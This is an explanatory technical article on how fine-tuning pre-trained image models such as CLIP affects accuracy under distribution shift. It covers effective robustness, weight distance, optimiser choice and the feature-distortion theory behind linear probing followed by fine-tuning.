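# Fine-tuning, distance from the pre-trained weights, and robustness to distribution shift

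## Pre-training, fine-tuning and how robustness is measured

A neural network uses a long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an answer, and training sets those weights. Pre-training uses a large and varied dataset, such as hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. Fine-tuning then continues training from the pre-trained weights on a smaller dataset for one particular task. The pre-trained weights are called the initialisation, written θ₀, and θ stands for the weights at any later point.

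Fine-tuning a pre-trained model usually gives higher accuracy than training one from scratch. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of ResNet-50, a standard image network. It reaches 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, when trained from scratch, and 98% when first pre-trained on a larger collection of unlabelled images. A pre-trained ResNet-50 that scores 98% on CIFAR-10 scores only 82% on STL, a different set of photographs of similar objects.

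Fine-tuning may not have caused such a gap, since STL may simply be harder. But fine-tuning often reduces accuracy on unfamiliar data to below that of the pre-trained model, and one popular remedy is to keep θ close to θ₀. Whether this works depends partly on how one measures robustness, and papers use several measures.

### Features, head and two ways of training them

Most of the network's layers convert an input x into a vector, the features, which serves as the network's internal description of that input. The last layer, the head, turns the features into a score for each possible answer. Kumar and colleagues write the whole model as f(x) = vᵀg_B(x), where B holds the weights that produce the features and v holds the weights of the head. (With more than two classes v becomes a matrix, one column per class.)

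Full fine-tuning updates v and B together. Linear probing freezes B at its pre-trained value B₀ and trains only v, so the features don't change. The pre-trained network usually has no head for the new task, so both methods start by adding one, normally with random weights. In that case, part of θ₀ is not pre-trained.

### How CLIP classifies images without training on the task

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model that gets its head in a different way. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network that output vectors in the same space. It was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Each training step adjusts the weights to increase the similarity (the cosine of the angle) between each image's vector and its own caption's vector, and to decrease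 the similarity between the image's vector and the vectors of all other captions in the batch.

To classify an image, one writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a {label}.", and runs the captions through the text network. The predicted class is the one whose caption vector is most similar to the image's vector. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy, matching the original ResNet-50. CLIP used none of ImageNet's training photographs. A model used this way, without training on the task's own data, is called a zero-shot model.

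The wording of the captions affects accuracy somewhat. Class names can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for crane the machine and crane the bird. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by using the photo template instead of class names alone, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 templates.

CLIP is useful for studying fine-tuning because its caption vectors form a classification head. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix W, the classifier is f(x) = g(x)ᵀW, the same form as any other network with a linear last layer. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, use this head as the starting point for fine-tuning. Every weight in θ₀ then comes from pre-training, and researchers can test the model on any dataset before and after fine-tuning and compare the scores directly. For this reason, much of the evidence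 on robustness and fine-tuning comes from CLIP.

### Test data like and unlike the fine-tuning data

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct answers on new examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the same quantity for the same task on examples from a different source. In the notation of Kumar and colleagues, the two expected losses are

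L_id(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] for (x, y) ~ P_id, and L_ood(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] for (x, y) ~ P_ood,

where ℓ scores a single answer and only the distribution changes. For images, *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) describes the usual case as one where the class labels stay fixed while the visual appearance varies. A lemon is still a lemon in embroidery.

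Studies in this literature mostly measure robustness on five companion test sets to ImageNet. Some of these differ from the original much more than others.

ImageNet-V2 was meant to differ very little from ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images by repeating the original procedure, with the same photo-sharing site, similar upload dates and the same instructions to labellers. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points across the models they tried. ImageNet-R differs much more from ImageNet. It contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the dataset, reports that a ResNet-50's error rate rose from 7.9% on ordinary ImageNet images of those classes to 63.9% on ImageNet-R.

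*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, mostly from image searches for "sketch of" the class name. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes ObjectNet as a set of crowd-sourced photographs with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Of ObjectNet's classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet's.

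ImageNet-A differs from the other four test sets. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) built it by downloading real photographs and keeping 7,500 that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so its difficulty is specific to one model. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found that models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, while among stronger models each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Many papers report OOD accuracy as an average over the five test sets, which therefore combines rather different kinds of measurement. The same five sets are still standard. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), for example, uses them to test fine-tuned CLIP models.

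DomainNet and WILDS are also common benchmarks. DomainNet sorts images of the same classes by style (real, painting, clipart, sketch, quickdraw and infograph), so a researcher can train on one style and test on another. WILDS contains datasets with shifts from practical applications, including satellite images from different regions (FMoW) and wildlife photographs from different places (iWildCam).

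"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) is defined relative to a reference, which for a fine-tuned model is the fine-tuning data, not the pre-training data. Wortsman and colleagues use the terms "reference accuracy" and "shifted accuracy" instead of in-distribution (ID) and OOD accuracy, because ImageNet is not in-distribution for a zero-shot model, which was never trained on it.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that at least 7.9% of a 200-million-image web dataset of the kind used to train CLIP models, or about 16 million images, consists of renditions such as sketches. The lower bound for ImageNet's training set was 0.4%. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, its accuracy on renditions dropped markedly. CLIP's skill with sketches therefore seems to come in large part from having seen sketches in training.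 If fine-tuning on photographs reduces that skill, the model is probably losing something it learned directly, more than a general ability to handle unfamiliar kinds of images.

### Effective robustness

OOD accuracy alone is an awkward measure of robustness, because models that do better on the original test set also tend to do better on the shifted one. Taori and colleagues compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift with one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still one point more accurate on the shifted data, but they would call the first more robust because it lost only 5 points, while the second lost 14.

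Their remedy was to ask how accurate a model *ought* to be under the shift, given its ID accuracy. This turns out to have a good answer, at least for ImageNet. Across a large collection of models with no special robustness training, ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy closely. For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues fitted the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

The best model in their collection had 82.9% on ImageNet, for which the line gives 71.8%, and its measured accuracy was 72.2%. A baseline curve β generalises this line: β(x) is the OOD accuracy one expects from an ordinary model with ID accuracy x. Effective robustness is whatever is left over:

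ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f)),

where Acc_ref is accuracy on the reference (ID) test set and Acc_shift is accuracy on the shifted one. An ordinary model has ρ near zero. Zero-shot CLIP does not: the line above predicts 64.4% on ImageNet-V2 for a model with CLIP's 76.2% on ImageNet, and CLIP scores 70.1%.

A straight line fitted to raw accuracies can predict impossible values near the ends of the range (this one goes negative below about 18%), so later papers fit the line after applying the logit transformation, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which gives the log odds of a correct answer. The baseline is then logit β(x) = w · logit(x) + b, with w and b fitted to the ordinary models.

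The following numbers are invented, to show the arithmetic. Let w = 1 and b = −ln 3, which means that the shift divides the odds of a correct answer by three. An ordinary model with 75% ID accuracy has odds of 3 to 1; dividing by three gives 1 to 1, so β(75%) = 50%. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, so β(90%) = 75%. Now take a pre-trained model and two ways of fine-tuning it:

| Invented model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | β | ρ |
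|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 75% | 70% | 50% | +20 |
| Fine-tuned, recipe A | 90% | 78% | 75% | +3 |
| Fine-tuned, recipe B | 90% | 66% | 75% | −9 |

Recipe B harmed the model, which now gets fewer OOD examples right than before fine-tuning. Recipe A improved OOD accuracy by 8 points but lost 17 points of effective robustness because its ID accuracy rose faster. A paper could truthfully report that both recipes "reduce robustness". Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, observed the pattern of recipe A in real models and stressed that effective robustness is distinct from absolute OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues had already proposed reporting a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes (+8 points for A and −4 for B).

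The baseline also depends on the choice of ID test set, which is a weakness. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned web photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust on ImageNet-V2 when ImageNet accuracy was the predictor, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the predictor was accuracy on held-out YFCC data. Shi and colleagues then fitted β to both ID accuracies at once. For CLIP models trained on LAION, another web collection, this reduced average effective robustness over four of the ImageNet shifts from about 6 points to zero.

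This makes zero-shot CLIP's robustness somewhat less impressive. It matters less for claims about fine-tuning that rest on raw accuracy. If a model recognised 60% of sketches before fine-tuning and 58% after, its accuracy on sketches fell, whatever the baseline. A fall in ρ by itself is more ambiguous, since it may only mean that a web-trained model now behaves like an ordinary ImageNet model. The two-test-set method also requires knowing what the model was trained on, so researchers cannot apply it directly to models with private training data.

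### Weight distance

The size of the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights is the weight distance, usually the Euclidean norm

‖θ − θ₀‖ = √( Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)² ).

The distance between the fine-tuned and pre-trained weights is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each weight. Some papers call this distance deviation. Wortsman and colleagues test a version of fine-tuning that adds a squared-distance penalty, λ‖θ − θ₀‖², to the training loss, where λ sets how strongly the penalty pulls the model towards its zero-shot weights, θ₀.

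The distance depends only on the weights, not on the data or the network's outputs. A million weights that each move by 0.001 give a distance of 1, and so does a single weight that moves by 1. Where the head starts from random numbers, its distance from that part of θ₀ carries little information about what the model learned in pre-training. Linear probing is an extreme case because the weights that produce the features do not move at all. Even so, Radford and colleagues found that fitting a linear classifier on CLIP's frozen features slightly lowered average accuracy under distribution shift.

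### OOD accuracy, forgetting and adversarial robustness

The "robustness" of a fine-tuned model can mean its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on the fine-tuning task, its ability at other tasks, or its resistance to attack. Papers often don't distinguish between these.

What follows is about OOD accuracy on the same task, such as how well a model fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs recognises sketches of the same classes. Forgetting is a loss of ability on *other* tasks, as when that model gets worse at identifying aircraft types or reading street numbers. Researchers often use forgetting as evidence about OOD accuracy, and there is a decent argument for this, since forgetting and low OOD accuracy may both come from damage to features that many tasks share. But the evidence is indirect, because a model could lose the features that distinguish aircraft, which ImageNet barely uses, and keep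 everything it needs for sketches of dogs. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) measures the two separately, with one set of experiments on the ImageNet shifts and another on how ImageNet-tuned models perform on unrelated datasets.

Adversarial robustness is resistance to small changes in the input that an attacker computes in order to cause a mistake. The terms can be confusing because they are also used for images without such changes. The images in ImageNet-A are called "natural adversarial examples", although nobody altered them, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports an "attack success rate" on ImageNet-R, which contains images such as paintings. Taori and colleagues found essentially no correlation between resistance to computed attacks and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (r = −0.05).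 However, models with adversarial training had positive effective robustness to the small differences between neighbouring video frames, and some did well on ImageNet-R.

A model can have a smaller gap between its error rates on ordinary and shifted images and still make more errors on the shifted ones. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the gap between ordinary images and ImageNet-R was 43.5 percentage points for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, against 56.0 for the standard version. But the adversarially trained model had a higher error rate on both sets, with 25.1% against 7.9% on ordinary images and 68.6% against 63.9% on ImageNet-R.

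## How robustness falls during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues tracked effective robustness (ρ, the OOD accuracy above the baseline) throughout fine-tuning by testing each model after every epoch, or pass through the training data. They fine-tuned six standard image networks, from AlexNet to a wide ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 after pre-training on ImageNet, and measured OOD accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set. They also fine-tuned Big Transfer (BiT) models on ImageNet and measured their OOD accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. BiT models are large ResNets pre-trained on JFT, a Google-internal collection of 300 million images. For comparison, they trained networks of the same designs from random weights.

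The pre-trained models' effective robustness, ρ, started near zero, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then shrank. By the end, it had largely disappeared on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2. Some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, but the researchers could not identify why. The randomly initialised models never had significant effective robustness. The pattern held across learning rates and two loss functions.

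Larger models and larger, more varied pre-training datasets mostly gave higher peak robustness. Fine-tuning a model on ImageNet, which is narrower than the pre-training data, before fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about 1 point. At its peak, the best JFT model correctly classified about 10% of the ImageNet images that every ordinary comparison model got wrong, so it was not just an ordinary model at an earlier stage of training.

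### How much of the rise and fall is real

OOD accuracy kept rising throughout these runs, as with recipe A in the invented example earlier, and part of the peak in ρ comes from how ρ is defined. Even a perfectly robust model, whose OOD accuracy always equals its ID accuracy, would have a ρ that rises and then falls. Under the baseline that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2, logit(β(x)) = 0.92 · logit(x) − 0.49, its ρ would be about 2.5 points at 10% accuracy, 13 points at 60% and 8 points at 90%. When they divided the measured ρ by the ρ of a perfectly robust model at the same ID accuracy, the peak disappeared and a slow, mostly steady decline remained. The decline in robustness therefore seems real, but the early rise is probably in large part an artefact.

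Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, found that the formula used to measure robustness can determine whether it rises or falls with longer training. The models were small vision transformers that started from random weights and learned to copy another network's attention maps (which parts of an image the network combines with which). Over fifteen runs, robustness rose with the length of training when measured as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy (correlation 0.978), but fell when measured as the excess over a fitted baseline.

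Andreassen and colleagues trained only the head in most of the BiT experiments. In the six CIFAR-10 networks, ρ followed about the same course whether they trained the head or every weight. Head-only training does not change the features, so damage to the features cannot explain the loss of ρ in those runs.

### Remedies that did not work

Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep ρ high at high ID accuracy, and none succeeded.

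A replay buffer mixes pre-training images into the fine-tuning data so that the model continues to train on its old task. Without replay, a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. With replay, it finished at 63% on ImageNet but kept no more effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1. This is only one small network and one mild shift, but it is a fairly clear case where replay prevented most of the forgetting without improving robustness.

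They also suspected that the new, randomly initialized head contributed to the loss of robustness. To avoid using one, they matched each CIFAR-10 class to the corresponding ImageNet classes and started from the pre-trained ImageNet head, but this made no significant difference. In an early test of anchoring, limited to the last layer, they then penalized the head's squared distance from its pre-trained weights. A weak penalty slightly reduced ID accuracy without improving ρ, and a strong one kept the model from reaching high ID accuracy.

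Fine-tuning on only the hardest 5,000 CIFAR-10 images raised ρ but lowered ID accuracy. Starting with the full dataset and gradually removing the easy images did not help.

### The drop from zero-shot to fine-tuned CLIP

CLIP gives stronger evidence of harm, because its raw accuracy on shifted data can fall below where it started. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of the model, on ImageNet in two ways, with these results (accuracy in %):

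| Test set | Zero-shot | Head only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

Full fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.6 points but lowered average accuracy across five test sets with distribution shift by 4.8 points. Accuracy rose by 6.3 points on ImageNet-V2, the test set most like ImageNet, and fell on the other four, by up to 12.3 points on ImageNet-A.

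Most of the loss in robustness came from training the layers below the head. Training only the head raised ImageNet accuracy by 8.6 points and lowered accuracy under distribution shift by 0.8 points. Training all the weights raised ImageNet accuracy by one more point, for a total gain of 9.6, and lowered accuracy under shift by another four points.

The size of the drop varies a lot between models. Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned BASIC-L, another image-text model, which gained 1.9 points on ImageNet while its average accuracy under shift fell from 84.1% to 76.3%. For ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, the average barely changed (74.6% to 75.0%), and for a vision transformer pre-trained on JFT it rose from 65.3% to 69.8%. The training recipes also differed, so it is hard to tell how much of this variation comes from the models themselves. For example, BASIC-L was fine-tuned with a different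 loss function and on only half of ImageNet's training images. Fine-tuning can also raise OOD accuracy substantially on tasks where the zero-shot model does very poorly, such as classifying satellite images.

### A newer model

The drop also appears in SigLIP 2, an image-text model from 2025, and is larger than in CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC, which all date from 2021. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* reports that fine-tuning the ViT-B/16 version on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy from 78.5% to 82.8%, while its average accuracy over four of the shifts (all but ObjectNet) fell from 71.8% to 60.5%. Accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 91.7% to 75.1% and on ImageNet-A from 55.2% to 37.4%, while accuracy on ImageNet-V2 rose by only 1 point.

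A better pre-trained model may lose more robustness because it starts with more, but the fine-tuning settings could also have contributed to the loss. The paper's standard setup is ten epochs in batches of 32 images, or about 400,000 weight updates. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ALIGN for 40,000 updates, with larger batches.

Work on image-text models still treats the loss of robustness as an open problem. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, describes how ordinary fine-tuning severely reduces performance under distribution shift and on classes absent from the fine-tuning data.

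### ID accuracy does not reveal the damage

People fine-tuning a model normally choose settings such as the learning rate, which scales each update, by comparing accuracy on held-out ID data. Wortsman and colleagues varied these settings for CLIP ViT-B/16, a smaller model than the one in the table above, and found that this procedure can select a much less robust model. After ten epochs, learning rates of 3·10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁶ gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points.

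Raising the learning rate over a wider range, from 10⁻⁷ to 3·10⁻⁵, increased ImageNet (ID) accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy under shift by 8, so selecting the rate by ID accuracy would mean choosing the less robust model. Stronger data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) showed similar trends. Lower learning rates, fewer epochs and early stopping all reduced the loss of robustness, but none matched averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones.

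Depending on the recipe, two fine-tuned versions of the same model can have the same ImageNet accuracy but differ in robustness. Wortsman and colleagues' fully fine-tuned ViT-B/16 scores 81.3% on ImageNet, 65.6% on ImageNet-R and 36.7% on ImageNet-A. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* lists another group's fine-tuned ViT-B/16, which also scores 81.3% on ImageNet but reaches 71.3% on ImageNet-R and 44.5% on ImageNet-A. Averaged over the four shifts that both report, the first model lost about 4.5 points relative to zero-shot CLIP, and the second lost less than half a point.

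*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports 65.6% and 36.6% for its fine-tuned baseline on the same two shifted datasets. These figures add little independent evidence because they are so close to the 2021 figures that they may not come from a new training run.

### What moves the weights far

Training changes the weights in many small steps. If η_t is the learning rate at step t and u_t is the direction that the optimiser (the update rule) computes, then after T steps

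θ_T − θ₀ = −Σ η_t u_t, and so ‖θ_T − θ₀‖ ≤ Σ η_t ‖u_t‖.

The upper limit on weight distance therefore grows with the learning rate and the number of steps, and depends on the optimiser through u_t. The actual distance is usually much smaller because steps in different directions partly cancel.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that, in a small language model with 30 million weights, the distance between the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights was roughly proportional to the learning rate. The distance did not depend on the amount of pre-training.

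Longer training can also reduce OOD performance. *LiDAR-Anchored Collaborative Distillation for Robust 2D Representations* (2026) describes further training of DINOv2, an image model pre-trained without labels, on driving scenes from the nuScenes dataset. Training for 25 epochs instead of 1 improved results on nuScenes but worsened them on other datasets. This training used DINOv2's own method, not fine-tuning on labelled examples, but the trade-off is the same.

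The optimiser determines which weights move most. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient gᵢ, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. AdamW instead divides a running average of the gradient, mᵢ, by the square root of a running average of its square, vᵢ. Leaving out momentum and weight decay, the updates are

SGD: θᵢ ← θᵢ − η gᵢ, and AdamW: θᵢ ← θᵢ − η mᵢ / √vᵢ.

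If one weight has a steady gradient a hundred times larger than another's, SGD moves it a hundred times as far, while AdamW moves both by about the same amount.

Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, compared SGD with AdamW on seven pre-trained models and five datasets with distribution shifts. They tried six learning rates for each optimizer and chose the one with the best ID validation accuracy. On average, SGD reached 90.3% accuracy ID and 72.0% OOD, against 91.5% and 76.0% for AdamW. As in the learning-rate sweep, a small ID difference could go with a large OOD one. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird in the training data but not in the OOD test. For CLIP ViT-L/14 on this dataset, switching from SGD to AdamW raised ID accuracy from 97.3% to 98.8% and OOD accuracy from 65.0% to 85.2%.

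To explain the gap, the researchers measured each layer's gradients at θ₀, before any fine-tuning. In the newer models (vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network), the first layer, which turns image patches into vectors, had much larger gradients than the other layers, so SGD would change it much more. They tested this by freezing the first layer, which holds less than 1% of the weights, and training everything else with SGD. Average OOD accuracy rose from 72.0% to 76.7%, slightly above AdamW. Freezing the same layer under AdamW made little difference (76.5%), as expected if AdamW already avoids overtraining it.

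The large first-layer gradients seem to come from a mismatch between the pre-training and fine-tuning optimisers. When the researchers pre-trained the same ResNet design with AdamW and with SGD, only the AdamW version had large first-layer gradients, and it did worse OOD than the SGD version after both were fine-tuned with SGD.

AdamW is not always better than SGD. The two performed about equally on the older BiT ResNets. SGD usually did better on out-of-distribution data when models were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k (a larger version of ImageNet) and fine-tuned on Living-17, a set of animal photographs drawn from ImageNet that closely resemble the pre-training data.

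### Why these results do not isolate distance

The results on learning rate and duration show only a correlation between weight distance and OOD accuracy. A larger learning rate moves the weights further from θ₀, but it also makes each step coarser and can lead training to a different solution. Longer training also fits the fine-tuning data more closely. Any of these effects could lower OOD accuracy, with distance only a by-product. ImageNet accuracy was nearly equal at learning rates of 3·10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁶, so a difference in ID accuracy is an unlikely explanation, but this comparison doesn't rule out the others.

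Freezing the first layer is a more direct intervention, and it suggests that *where* the weights move matters a good deal. Fixing under 1% of the weights at θ₀ recovered more than 4 points of OOD accuracy, while the rest could still move. Testing the effect of total distance would require limiting that distance directly while keeping the learning rate, number of steps and optimiser the same.

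## How training on narrow data distorts pre-trained features

Kumar and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning does damage through feature distortion. Fine-tuning changes features more for inputs that resemble the training data than for other inputs. The head adapts to the changed features, so it poorly fits the features of unfamiliar inputs, which are still close to the pre-trained ones.

They proved that this happens in a very simple network and then looked for it in real image models.

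### Features change only along the training data

The simple network, f(x) = vᵀBx, has two linear layers and a single output. The matrix B turns an input of d numbers into k features. The network can only compute linear functions, since f(x) = wᵀx with w = Bᵀv, but it is still useful for studying fine-tuning because many settings of v and B fit the training data perfectly, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting weights. This holds at the sizes Kumar and colleagues suggest as typical, with 10,000 input dimensions, 100 features and training inputs that span 5,000 directions.

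With squared error as the training loss L, the gradient with respect to B is

∇_B L = 2 Σᵢ (vᵀBxᵢ − yᵢ) v xᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over the training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). Every term ends in a training input. Let u be a direction at right angles to all of them, so that xᵢᵀu = 0 for every i. Then (∇_B L)u = 0, and training never changes Bu, the features of u. Along the training inputs the gradient is generally not zero, so those features do change. An unfamiliar input usually has one component along the training directions and another outside them. Fine-tuning updates the features of the first component only, but the head multiplies both.

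The proof also relies on the known result that, in linear networks, the matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ stays constant under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps. The head therefore can't grow unless the features grow too. A head that starts at zero or at random numbers usually has to change a lot to fit the task, and the features change with it.

### A worked example

Suppose the input has two dimensions and the model has one feature. The true function is y = w*ᵀx with w* = (1, 1), so the correct output is the sum of the two inputs. The feature B = (b₁, b₂) starts at the ideal value found in pre-training, B₀ = (1, 1)/√2 ≈ (0.707, 0.707), and the head starts at v = 0. The fine-tuning set is a single example, x = (1, 0) with y = 1. Its second input is zero, so b₂ stays at 0.707 throughout fine-tuning.

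Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together but keeps v² − b₁² at its initial value of −1/2. Training stops when the model fits its training example, which means v·b₁ = 1. Substituting b₁ = 1/v gives v⁴ + v²/2 − 1 = 0, so v ≈ 0.884 and b₁ ≈ 1.132. On the unfamiliar input (0, 1), the model predicts v·b₂ ≈ 0.625 instead of the correct answer, 1.

Linear probing keeps both feature weights at 0.707 and fits the training example by setting the head to v = √2. With that head, the model also predicts 1 on (0, 1).

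| | v | b₁ | b₂ | Prediction on (1, 0) | Prediction on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.884 | 1.132 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Linear probing | 1.414 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 | 1 |

The error arises because b₁ grows while b₂ doesn't. Feature growth alone does no harm, because a smaller head can undo it.

If fine-tuning starts from the probed head instead of from zero, the model already fits its one example, so both gradients are zero and the weights don't change.

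In this example, the model with the larger total weight distance is the one that makes no errors. The weights move 1.41 in linear probing and 0.98 in fine-tuning (counting v and b₁ together). All of the probed model's movement is in the head, which was not pre-trained, so the model loses nothing it learned in pre-training.

### The general bound

Kumar and colleagues extend this to any number of inputs and features. Suppose the truth is y = v*ᵀB*x, and let w* = B*ᵀv*. Their Theorem 3.3 puts a lower limit on the OOD error at every moment t of fine-tuning:

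√L_ood(t) ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ_max / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ].

The quantities on the right are:

- φ, the initial head error, with φ² = |(v₀ᵀv*)² − (v*ᵀv*)²|. It is zero if the head v₀ starts at the ideal head v*, and usually large if it starts at zero or at random.
- ε, the feature error. It is an upper limit on the distance between B₀ and B*, after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible.
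- cos θ_max, the angle term. It compares the input directions that the pre-trained features respond to with the directions outside the training data. Take the unit vector among the feature directions that lies most nearly within the training data, and project it onto the outside directions. The length of that projection is cos θ_max.
- σ_min(Σ), the smallest singular value of Σ = E[xxᵀ] for OOD inputs. It measures how much these inputs extend in the direction they use least.

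The sign in front of ε is negative, so worse pre-trained features make the bound weaker. This is a little odd, but it arises because errors from pre-training and fine-tuning could in principle cancel. Once ε is large enough, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. It also guarantees nothing if some feature direction lies entirely within the training data, because cos θ_max is then zero.

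In the worked example v* = √2, so φ = 2. With ε = 0, cos θ_max = 0.707 and Σ equal to the identity matrix, the formula gives 0.24, and the actual root error is 0.375. (Strictly, the theorem needs a few more input dimensions than the example has. Adding a third input that the truth ignores satisfies the condition and leaves these numbers the same.)

### Why stopping early does not help

The right-hand side of the bound doesn't contain t, so the bound holds whenever training stops. Suppose that at some point in training the model did well on inputs outside the training directions. Their features are still the pre-trained ones, so the head would have to be close to v*. But the head started far from v*, and the conserved quantity implies that the features along the training directions would have changed a lot as the head moved, so the model would be wrong on inputs along those directions.

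The worked example has the same conflict. A head of √2 would give the correct prediction on (0, 1), but conservation would require b₁ = √2.5 ≈ 1.58, and the prediction on (1, 0) would be 2.24 instead of 1. In the actual run, v rises steadily from 0 to 0.884 and the prediction on (0, 1) rises with it to 0.625, so stopping earlier would make that prediction lower.

### What the theory assumes

In the same setting, linear probing does much better than fine-tuning OOD if the pre-trained features are good. As B₀ approaches B*, the ratio of linear probing's OOD loss to fine-tuning's goes to zero. Fine-tuning does better on ID data when the features are slightly wrong, because it can adjust them to fit the task exactly, which no head on frozen features can do.

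These results are for a linear network trained on squared error with infinitesimally small steps. They also require that a single set of features suits both ID and OOD inputs, that pre-training came close to finding it, and that OOD inputs reach well outside the span of the training data. The requirement of good features is plausible when pre-training covered both kinds of input, as CLIP's probably did with sketches. The span requirement is harder to apply to a deep network, where updating on one image generally changes the features of every other image at least slightly.

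### Ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues then compared fine-tuning and linear probing on six training sets with ten OOD test sets. They also tested linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT), which trains the head alone and then all the weights. The theory suggests LP-FT because a probed head should have a much smaller φ than a random one.

Most of the models were ResNet-50s, pre-trained either as part of CLIP or with MoCo-v2, a method that learns features from unlabelled images. The ImageNet experiments used CLIP's ViT-B/16. Learning rates and stopping times were chosen by in-distribution accuracy. In Living-17, the training set and the out-of-distribution test contain different kinds of animal from the same class, such as black bears in training and polar bears in the test. Entity-30 is split the same way but has broader classes, such as fruit. The DomainNet models were trained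 on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. The FMoW models were trained on images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe.

| OOD test (accuracy in %) | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
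| DomainNet | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Average of all ten OOD tests | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Average of the six ID tests | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |

The averages also include the four ImageNet shifts. Linear probing beat fine-tuning by 18 points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A and by 6 on ImageNet-Sketch, but lost by 2 on ImageNet-V2.

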